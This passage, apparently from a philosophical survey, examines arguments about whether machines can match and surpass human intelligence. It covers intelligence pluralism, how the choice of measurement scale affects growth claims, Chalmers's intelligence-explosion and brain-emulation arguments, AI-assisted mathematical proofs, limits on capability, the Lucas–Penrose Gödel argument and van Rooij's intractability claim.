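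Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this but go further, denying that intelligence has a single scale with a well-defined top or human level. On a single scale, a machine rising from below us to above us would have to pass through an overall human level, even if its strengths and weaknesses were unlike ours, just as every hiker who reaches a summit passes the three-quarter mark. If they are right, the exact date AI reaches "human level" depends on how much weight each ability is given.

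Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of thinking *familiar intelligence* and expect AI to be *strange intelligence*, combining superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. In one of their examples, a change to a picture that no person could see can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifier never understood the picture, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. People are fooled by optical illusions, and nobody treats this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. So neither one absurd mistake nor one brilliant result shows how capable an AI system is overall, which Firestone's distinction between performance and competence also implies.

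They also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as our minds and AI systems are built differently, so an advanced savant is more likely than superintelligence in virtually all tasks. This prediction does not follow from the argument about scales. In the example, a machine that scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.61 would still have an odd profile, but it would beat the person at all three tasks. Judging whether people will keep a lead somewhere requires evidence about actual systems, including how uneven their abilities are and whether the gaps are closing.

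### Learning and specialisation

Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure what a system can do or how efficiently it learns. An adult can do far more than a young child, for example, but the child may learn faster. The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in terms of learning in 2019. His definition, quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, is a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this as capability per unit of input.

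The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a machine scores 90% on a task after studying a million examples, and a person scores 60% after studying a hundred. The machine is more capable, but the person may well be more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Chollet's definition also explains why memorised answers seem unimpressive, since they take a lot of input and help with little else. Researchers still need weights, though. They have to decide which tasks to include, and now also how to count different inputs, which Ord lists as including training data, built-in knowledge and the computation used to train and run a system.

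*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, claims that human abilities are specialised. It gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen is brilliant compared with other people, but it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. The paper concludes that humans are bad at chess, and that we don't notice because we compare ourselves with each other.

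Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Most of the disagreement arises because Hassabis and Musk are describing what brains could do in principle, while the paper is describing what they can do in a lifetime.

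The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem that no single learning method is best for every problem. However, the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those with no pattern to find, and the problems people care about are far from a random sample of these. A machine could be bad at most conceivable tasks and still beat us at everything we do. If human abilities really are narrow, it would have fewer tasks to beat us at.

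### The distance between two abilities

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they could still disagree about whether progress was speeding up. Ord thinks far fewer people recognise this problem than recognise the difficulty of defining intelligence.

His simplest example is chess. In the model behind chess ratings, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A hypothetical program starts level with an opponent whose strength never changes, and gains 100 Elo points a year. The table ignores draws.

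| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The last three columns describe the same games. The program improves at a steady rate in Elo points, exponentially in odds, and quickly in the share of games won until it almost stops improving. Some papers claim that chess programs, unlike AI in other fields, have improved only linearly. Ord points out that they could equally have called the progress exponential.

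A change of measure can even make steady progress look explosive. If a system completes a proportion p of its tasks correctly, it averages 1/(1 − p) tasks per failure. If p starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month, the system averages 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine. After ten months the average is infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

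Ord compares this to a "coordinate singularity" in physics. An early mathematical description of black holes contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. Time horizons measure the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, and Ord warns that they behave somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, which is much less than infinite intelligence.

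Some conclusions still hold when the measure changes. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one of them reaches infinity at a finite date, so does the other, and this remains true after taking logarithms. The milder claim that growth is faster than exponential may not hold after such a change. A quantity that grows as e^(e^t) is super-exponential, but its logarithm grows as e^t, an ordinary exponential, and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line. Reliability and time between failures are not similar in Ord's sense, because reliability can never exceed 100%.

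The choice of scale is a problem for arguments about an intelligence explosion. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He responded by considering only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. But his argument depends on proportions, and we are much better at judging intuitively that one person is cleverer than another than at judging by what percentage. Whether a 10% gain in intelligence leads to another 10% gain or only a 5% gain depends partly on how we number the scale.

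Claims about how fast AI is improving are better supported when the units mean something outside the test. If the cost of having a machine review a contract halves every year, that matters to anyone who pays lawyers, but it doesn't show that the machine's intelligence is doubling.

### Surpassing people one domain at a time

None of this refutes the claim that machines will surpass people in every domain. If the machine in the earlier example raised its score on Task C from 0.10 to 0.61, it would beat the person at all three tasks. It would then rank ahead under any set of positive weights and any rescaling that preserved the order of scores within each task. A mild pluralist can accept this, because the comparison doesn't require deciding how much one ability is worth relative to another.

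Pluralism still causes some trouble here, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a few exceptions, and anyone who dismisses them as unimportant is in effect giving them a weight of zero. Each domain is also a collection of tasks. Medicine includes reading scans, operating and explaining bad news, so a claim that a machine is better "at medicine" may depend on an unstated weighting of those tasks. Dividing medicine into narrower tasks makes each comparison clearer but also makes it more likely that people will outperform the machine on at least one.

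Claims about *outpacing* people are more vulnerable, because who is improving faster depends on the scale. Suppose that people improve from 0.9 to 1.0 on a test while a machine improves from 0.1 to 0.4. The machine has gained 0.3 and the people only 0.1. Squaring all the scores keeps them in the same order, but the machine now gains 0.15 and the people gain 0.19.

The ambiguity disappears once the machine overtakes people, because moving from below them to above them means it gained more than they did on every scale that preserves the order. Before that point, even the claim that it is catching up may depend on how the test is scored. Pluralism and the problem of spacing therefore undermine overall rankings and growth rates much more than they undermine the claim that machines will beat us in one domain after another. However, forecasters usually use growth rates to predict when that will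 happen.

### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers anticipated the objection that general intelligence does not exist, so he restated his argument with a *self-amplifying capacity*, G, such as programming ability, in place of intelligence. The argument requires that we can create systems with more of G than we have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. If the first machine has 10% more of G than its makers, it can build one with at least 10% more again. After 49 generations, G would be more than a hundred times the human level.

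Most people do not care about programming ability (G) for its own sake, so Chalmers adds a second capacity, H, such as the ability to do science. His argument requires only that raising G far enough can bring H to any level, even if the two increase at different rates. If a hundredfold gain in H took a thousandfold gain in G, the process would take 73 generations instead of 49.

Chalmers admits that the link between G and H is not guaranteed, and he finds it more plausible for science than for happiness. He also says that G only needs to improve the ability to *build* systems with H, since a very good programmer might be miserable and still know how to create a happy machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that our own point of view would distort any measure of intelligence we devised. In his reply to critics, Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something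 we care about, so an explosion in it would still matter a great deal.

This restatement deals well with the ranking problem, because G is a single capacity and H can be any capacity that someone chooses. It does not remove the spacing problem, because "proportionate" still refers to ratios. Any endless series of improvements can be scored so that it looks like an explosion. If the first system gets a score of 1, the next 2, then 4, then 8, G doubles every generation, however tiny the real improvements are.

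The argument therefore depends heavily on H. If G is the time between failures and H is the number of tasks out of 100 that a system gets right, G can grow without limit while H never exceeds 100. Chalmers's conditions rule this case out by requiring that enough G can produce any level of H. But this requirement is a claim about how abilities are connected in real systems, and it needs evidence.

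Ord gives a reason to doubt that the connection holds everywhere. Much recent progress in AI has come from training models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Where results are hard to score cleanly, performance may level off, and current methods might fail even with unlimited computation. Programs can often be tested by running them, so programming ability could keep improving long after other abilities had stalled.

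## Arguments that machines can reach and pass the human level

An intelligence explosion can start only if people can build a machine capable of starting it. Chalmers gives two arguments that people can build a machine at least as capable as an average human. Both arguments predate today's language models and do not depend on how those models work.

### Copying the brain

The *emulation argument*, as Chalmers sets it out, has three premises:

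1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulation of the brain would be an AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating a brain means simulating its inner workings in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. For this argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone and sets consciousness aside, so the third premise is close to true by definition.

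The word "approximate" makes the second premise easier to satisfy. A weather simulation soon drifts away from the actual weather, but it still produces plausible weather. An emulated mathematician would likewise only have to be as good at mathematics as the original, without thinking the same thoughts.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process as closely as we like. But simulating every atom in a brain may never be practical, so the argument works in practice only if a simpler description, perhaps of cells and their connections, captures everything that matters for intelligence. Nobody knows how much detail that would take. In his reply to critics, Chalmers guessed that people would simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure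 of neurons and the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were rough guesses. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had suggested that decades might be enough.

The emulation argument therefore supports human-level machines within a few centuries, but gives little reason to expect them by any particular date this century. Those who think no computation could equal a mind reject one of its premises, but some of their reasons don't count against machines in general. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that if so, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes.

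### What evolution shows

Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. In the *evolutionary argument*, Chalmers infers from this that people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. They wouldn't have to repeat the history of life, because any similar process that led to an intelligent system would be enough.

In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Intelligence may be so hard to evolve that it appears on very few planets. Anyone who wonders how hard it is must live on one of those planets, so we can learn little about the odds from our own existence. To see why, suppose a trillion planets are suitable for life and compare two hypotheses.

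| | Intelligence evolves easily | Intelligence evolves by great luck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on each planet | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion |
| Planets where it evolves | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| Share of observers who find that it evolved on their own planet | 100% | 100% |

The evolution of intelligence on Earth is equally consistent with both columns. If the right-hand column is true, evolution succeeded on only about one planet in a billion, and engineers who imitated its methods might never succeed.

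Shulman and Bostrom offer a partial answer, which Chalmers finds fairly persuasive. They use the *self-indication assumption*, under which you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. If every successful planet has the same number of observers, the left-hand column contains 100 million times as many as the right, so someone who began with even odds would end up favouring the easy hypothesis by 100 million to one. The assumption is controversial because it would also make us nearly certain of any theory that implies an enormously larger population, before anyone had looked for physical evidence.

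Octopuses provide evidence that does not depend on this assumption. Observers must come from a planet where intelligence evolved at least once, but that planet need not have a second intelligent lineage. Octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from ours, which suggests that evolution can reach their level without extraordinary luck. This evidence does not cover the step from octopus or ape to human intelligence, which as far as we know happened only once on Earth.

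Because of these doubts, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation. That seems right, although the doubts matter less if engineers don't work by blind trial and error. They can study working brains and train models on text written by people, so even if evolution produced intelligence only through great luck, engineers don't need the same luck.

### The claim that AGI is already here

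In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen claimed in a *Nature* commentary that generally intelligent machines already exist "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They define general intelligence informally, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

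Chen and colleagues mainly argue that it is only fair to judge machines' intelligence the way we judge other people's, from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They say that some current models perform at a level comparable to human experts, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that an enormous look-up table containing a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks a good answer is much stronger evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person, because we know that people have human brains. Similarly, he says, a glance is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

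Maudlin's objection works against anyone who treats behaviour as proof of intelligence. It is weaker against the claim that machines can match people at tasks, which is only about results. He also credits the table's answers to its programmers, which is harder to accept when a machine finds a correct answer that nobody knew.

Other philosophers thought the commentary kept changing its standard. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then accuse critics of bias towards humans for saying that some of those tasks require a body. The commentary could avoid this by leaving physical tasks out of its definition from the start, as Morris and colleagues do.

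Will Conner argued that a generally intelligent system must form new goals and pursue them as circumstances change. The commentary compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Conner found this comparison far too brief, and he has a point even if intelligence in general doesn't require goals, because deciding what to work on is a large part of many jobs. An oracle could not run a laboratory unless somebody else knew which questions to ask, so it would fail some of the tasks in the commentary's definition.

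In their commentary, Chen and colleagues argued that a chess master who takes ten years to reach that level is as good as one who takes a single year. Elisa Freschi replied that a language model needs so much more language than an infant does that the comparison fails. They disagree about whether to measure what a system can do or how efficiently it learns. The commentary has a reasonable case for human-level ability on many typed tasks, but almost none for human-level learning efficiency.

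### From average to better than the best

Chalmers argues that AI is unlikely to stop at the level of a typical person, because people will probably build it by an *extendible method*, which he defines as one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He argues that they will be able to extend the method soon after building AI, and that doing so will produce AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human.

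Not every method of creating human-level intelligence is extendible, meaning that improving the method would produce greater intelligence. Chalmers gives the example of reproduction, since parents create human-level intelligence but getting better at conceiving wouldn't give them more intelligent children. Similarly, a perfect emulation of an average brain would only be average, though it might still help because researchers could run it on faster hardware or modify it. Machine learning looks much easier to extend, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

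Chalmers says that once the method is extendible, the rest of the argument follows from the definition. When Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers answered that a small, finite amount of extension is enough. That answer seems too quick, because his AI only has to equal an average human, while AI+ has to beat the most intelligent one. A method that could produce machines 5% better than the average person and no better would be extendible, but it would never produce AI+.

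In Go, machines moved quickly through the upper range of human skill. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. Chess took much longer. Programs played at the level of amateur club players in the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. In both games, machines kept improving after they passed the best humans.

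Critics of the extension premise can also argue that humans are already at or near the highest possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, since either would be quite a coincidence. Igor Aleksander supported the second view by arguing that designing a mind better than our own would require complete knowledge of our own minds. Chalmers replied that learning and artificial evolution can take routes quite different from human thought. AlphaGo's engineers built a program that played Go far better than they could, without needing to understand how a champion thinks.

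The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubted that people would get this far. He argued that if superintelligence is likely, superintelligent beings have probably already run huge numbers of simulated worlds, and we are probably living in one. Our creators would destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that the creators would probably leave most of their simulations running unobserved and could prevent leaks from those, so they would have little reason to interfere. Prinz also mentioned war and disease as possible obstacles. All of these are defeaters in Chalmers's sense, so they do not refute his argument.

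### What computers can do that brains cannot

Neurons are slow compared with electronic and optical hardware. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and light in an optical fibre travels two million times faster. A neuron also rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. We can't infer from these ratios how much faster a machine could think, because tens of billions of neurons work at the same time. But the ratios suggest that the speed of human thought is limited by our biology, and that thinking could happen faster in other hardware. Chalmers concludes that enhancing the brain with drugs, implants or genetic changes, while keeping a biological core, would at best be the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

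Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with computing power. Today's models can already take in several books within seconds. More hardware lets a system think faster or consider more possibilities at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move to a better computer, and its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned.

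The ability to be copied may be machines' most important advantage over people. A hospital that trains a surgeon has to start again with the next one. If 1,000 copies of a machine each spent a day on different cases and pooled what they learned, every copy would have the benefit of 1,000 working days, or about four working years. They could do this, for example, by averaging the changes that each copy's experience would make to the model's parameters. Genewein and colleagues warn that the record of another system's actions can leave out information that a learner needs to make its own decisions, so the real benefit would be smaller.

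These advantages make it unlikely that machines would stay level with people for long. Suppose a machine is as good at accounting as an average accountant. If its owner runs 10,000 copies at ten times human speed, the copies can do the work of 100,000 accountants, although none of them is any cleverer than the original. In Bostrom's terms, this would be a speed or collective superintelligence rather than a quality superintelligence, so it would not help with a problem that no accountant could ever solve.

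Digital systems have disadvantages too. Brain-like analogue hardware could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people think well partly because they communicate slowly. In his view, they can express only a tiny fraction of what they think, so they have to form compact ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can transmit everything may never learn to do this. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up some human ideas, but the researchers aren't sure this is enough. They conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least when groups of AI systems are counted.

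### Learning from people

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they might level off at about the writers' ability. In Klainerman's more careful version of this objection, books and papers record ideas after someone has put them into words. They leave out the imaginative thinking that first produced a new concept, so models can't learn from it.

A model that only imitates people can still do better than any one of them. Suppose that eleven doctors each diagnose a disease correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. A model that gave their majority answer would be right 92% of the time. In reality, doctors often make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain, and a majority vote cannot supply an answer that none of them has thought of.

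To get further, a system needs another source of information about what works. AlphaGo first learned from the games of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi, learned each game by playing itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo at Go. Human data had been a useful start, but it wasn't necessary and didn't limit how strong the systems could become. Go is an easy case, though, because the rules determine who has won.

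Mathematics is a better test because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has found, and software can check each step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. People still have to confirm that the statement proved is the problem they meant to solve.

The most thoroughly checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which dozens of people compiled within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, after two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was the right one and several proof checkers had accepted the argument. According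 to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified it separately and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not evidence against the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also mentions a rival human proof, claimed on the same day.

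Two results from OpenAI have been checked less thoroughly. On 8 September the company announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had shown how the equations for fluid motion can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The result concerns a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code and the 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so there is better evidence for the code than for the paper.

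OpenAI's other partly checked result is that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, chosen by OpenAI, said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The proof leaves open the mass gap, which is the other half of the prize problem.

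Several other results were unconfirmed at the time of these reports. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University say they have shown that a fluid can break down with no outside force, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that nobody outside their team had checked it. OpenAI has also announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. Experts had only begun to study these two results and most of the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October.

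The checked results are enough to refute the simple version of the objection. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the model to learn from, though mathematicians had been looking for one for 167 years. The Navier–Stokes work also shows the value of running many copies of an AI at once. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents ran simultaneously and reached the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, though an agent may achieve much less in an hour than a mathematician does.

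People contributed a great deal to this work. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". The physicist Edward Witten says that the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

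Klainerman's version of the objection, about inventing concepts, is therefore still unresolved. He points out that in the early nineteenth century Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by developing a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has so far done work like Abel's but not like Galois's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible.

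Klainerman wrote this in October, before the Riemann proof appeared, and the proof does not yet settle the matter. Alpöge admits he has not mastered the parts Claude worked out. Mathematicians will not know whether those parts contain an idea as good as Galois's until they understand them.

### The wrong kind of machine

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, he says, whereas children and animals learn how the physical world works by observing it and acting in it. He also thinks that language models plan badly and that researchers will need a different design. The results in mathematics weaken his point about planning, since a proof of that size requires a very long chain of reasoning, but they have little bearing on his point about the physical world.

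Genewein and colleagues agree that today's models have clear weaknesses in continual learning (acquiring new skills during use), very long tasks and robust planning. They also give a theoretical reason to think the current approach could lead to much more capable systems. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, combines a perfect predictor with a planner. A language model is a predictor that improves with scale, so a very large one with planning added might approximate AIXI. They do not consider this conclusive, because AIXI is impossible to compute and crude approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing for small gains.

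If LeCun is right, human-level AI will probably take longer than many companies expect. But his objection applies only to language models, so it doesn't weaken the emulation argument, which doesn't depend on them. LeCun himself expects machines to overtake people eventually.

### Ceilings

No machine, however intelligent, could do everything. Genewein and colleagues list limits set by physics, logic and the time experiments take. These limits are real, but a limit keeps machines from surpassing people only if people are already close to it.

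The weather, for example, is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend forecasts by about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty days. A superintelligence could not forecast the weather for a particular day next year, but a machine whose forecasts stayed accurate twenty days longer than ours would have surpassed us by a wide margin.

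Logic also limits what machines can do. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. As Klainerman explains, a program can search through all possible proofs and will eventually find one if it exists, but if none exists, it may search forever. There is no good evidence that human mathematicians can escape this limit, and the machine proofs of 2026 all lie within it. Other problems, such as working out perfect play in chess, are solvable in theory but would take impossibly long. Chess programs still easily beat every human.

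The need for experiments may be the most important limit in practice. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes that long whoever designs it. If a research project spends 80% of its time waiting for results, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would finish it only 1.25 times as fast. The machine could save more time by choosing better experiments, so that it needed fewer. This limit could make machines' lead in medicine much smaller than their lead in mathematics, but it gives human researchers no advantage, because they have to wait too.

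In some tasks, machines cannot outperform humans because no better performance is possible. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nobody can beat a fair roulette wheel. People who expect such a limit to keep machines from surpassing humans in some field need to show that the field is like these games. Professional Go players turned out to be far from perfect play, although before 2016 they could reasonably have argued that centuries of study had brought them close to it.

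## Arguments that machines cannot equal the human mind

The limits on weather forecasts and drug trials apply to people as well as machines, but some philosophers and scientists argue that human minds can do something, or have something, that machines never will. People will keep a lead in any task that machines can never do well, but machines that merely never understand what they are doing might still match or outdo people at every task.

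### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a theorem of mathematical logic proves that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and it is his main reason for thinking that no ordinary computer could do what the brain does.

The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer can check any proof. A computer that ran forever could list everything the system proves. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would also prove that F proves G, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because that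 is what it states.

Lucas's argument then goes as follows:

1. A machine that does mathematics can prove only what some formal system F proves.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and the same goes for any other machine.

Most logicians reject step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, and the mathematician probably cannot establish it either. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared.

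The gap is easy to miss because mathematicians are confident that the systems they normally use are consistent. But Lucas's argument has to hold for every machine, including one that reproduces all of a mathematician's abilities. That machine's formal system might run to millions of lines, and the mathematician would have to establish that they led to no contradiction. Experts have got this wrong with much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms. In 1902, when his second volume was already at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

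Lucas and Penrose answer that mathematicians can trust their own reasoning when they are most careful. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) points out that Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were both wary of assuming that human reasoning is infallible. In a 1947 lecture, Turing also asked for fair play for the machine, saying that theorems like Gödel's have no bearing on how intelligent a machine could be if it isn't claimed to be infallible. A language model that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects some of them isn't listing the theorems of a consistent system, so step 2 doesn't stop it from asserting G, with about as much justification as we have.

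In 1994, Penrose offered a version of the argument meant to avoid inspecting the formal system F line by line. Suppose a mathematician learned that F described her own reasoning exactly. She trusts her reasoning, so she would conclude that F was consistent and that its Gödel sentence, G, was true. But F cannot prove G, so F did not describe her reasoning. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the mistake is assuming that she *knows* her reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine, so the contradiction can't show that she isn't one.

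Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He preferred the first possibility, but nobody has ruled out the second.

If the argument were sound, it would apply to every digital computer, but it would give people an odd advantage. The philosopher C.H. Whiteley illustrated this in 1962 with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but that doesn't make them better at logic than Lucas. A machine that could not prove its own G might still do better than every mathematician on problems like the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody designed around that machine's limits.

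### Learning human behaviour from data

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (Iris van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is *intractable*. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic amount is enough. For example, if each extra bit of input doubled the number of steps, a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for a 100-bit input and 42 billion years for a 120-bit input.

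Van Rooij and colleagues allow that human thought could be a form of computation, but they argue that no one could find the right program in practice. They conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation s with what a person did in it, and the pairs come from a probability distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length K, that satisfies

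Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would suit situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. The margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. With a margin of 1/n² and n = 100, a success rate of 1.01% would be enough. Dr Ingenia's method also needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

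The problem only asks for an approximation that is slightly better than guessing. This rules out a common reply to intractability results, which is that an approximate solution would be good enough.

To prove that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable, given a standard assumption in computer science. The problem begins with strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to determine which is true. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method, she could run it on these strings and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, so under the same assumption she cannot have such a method.

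Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that Hirahara's strings need not resemble anything people do. A method could learn human behaviour very well and fail completely on the strings, in which case Dr Ingenia could not use it to solve Hirahara's problem. The proof works only if her method has to succeed on every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, which is much harder than learning how people behave.

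The proof uses no facts about human behaviour. Guerzhoy points out that one could therefore replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" throughout. The proof would then show that computers cannot learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, although neural networks have done this since 2012. It would also show that computers cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

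The proof shows that, in the worst case, any efficient learning method will be defeated by some distribution, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. For example, the behaviour to be learned could come from a cryptographic function, which its designers made as unpredictable as they could. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences.

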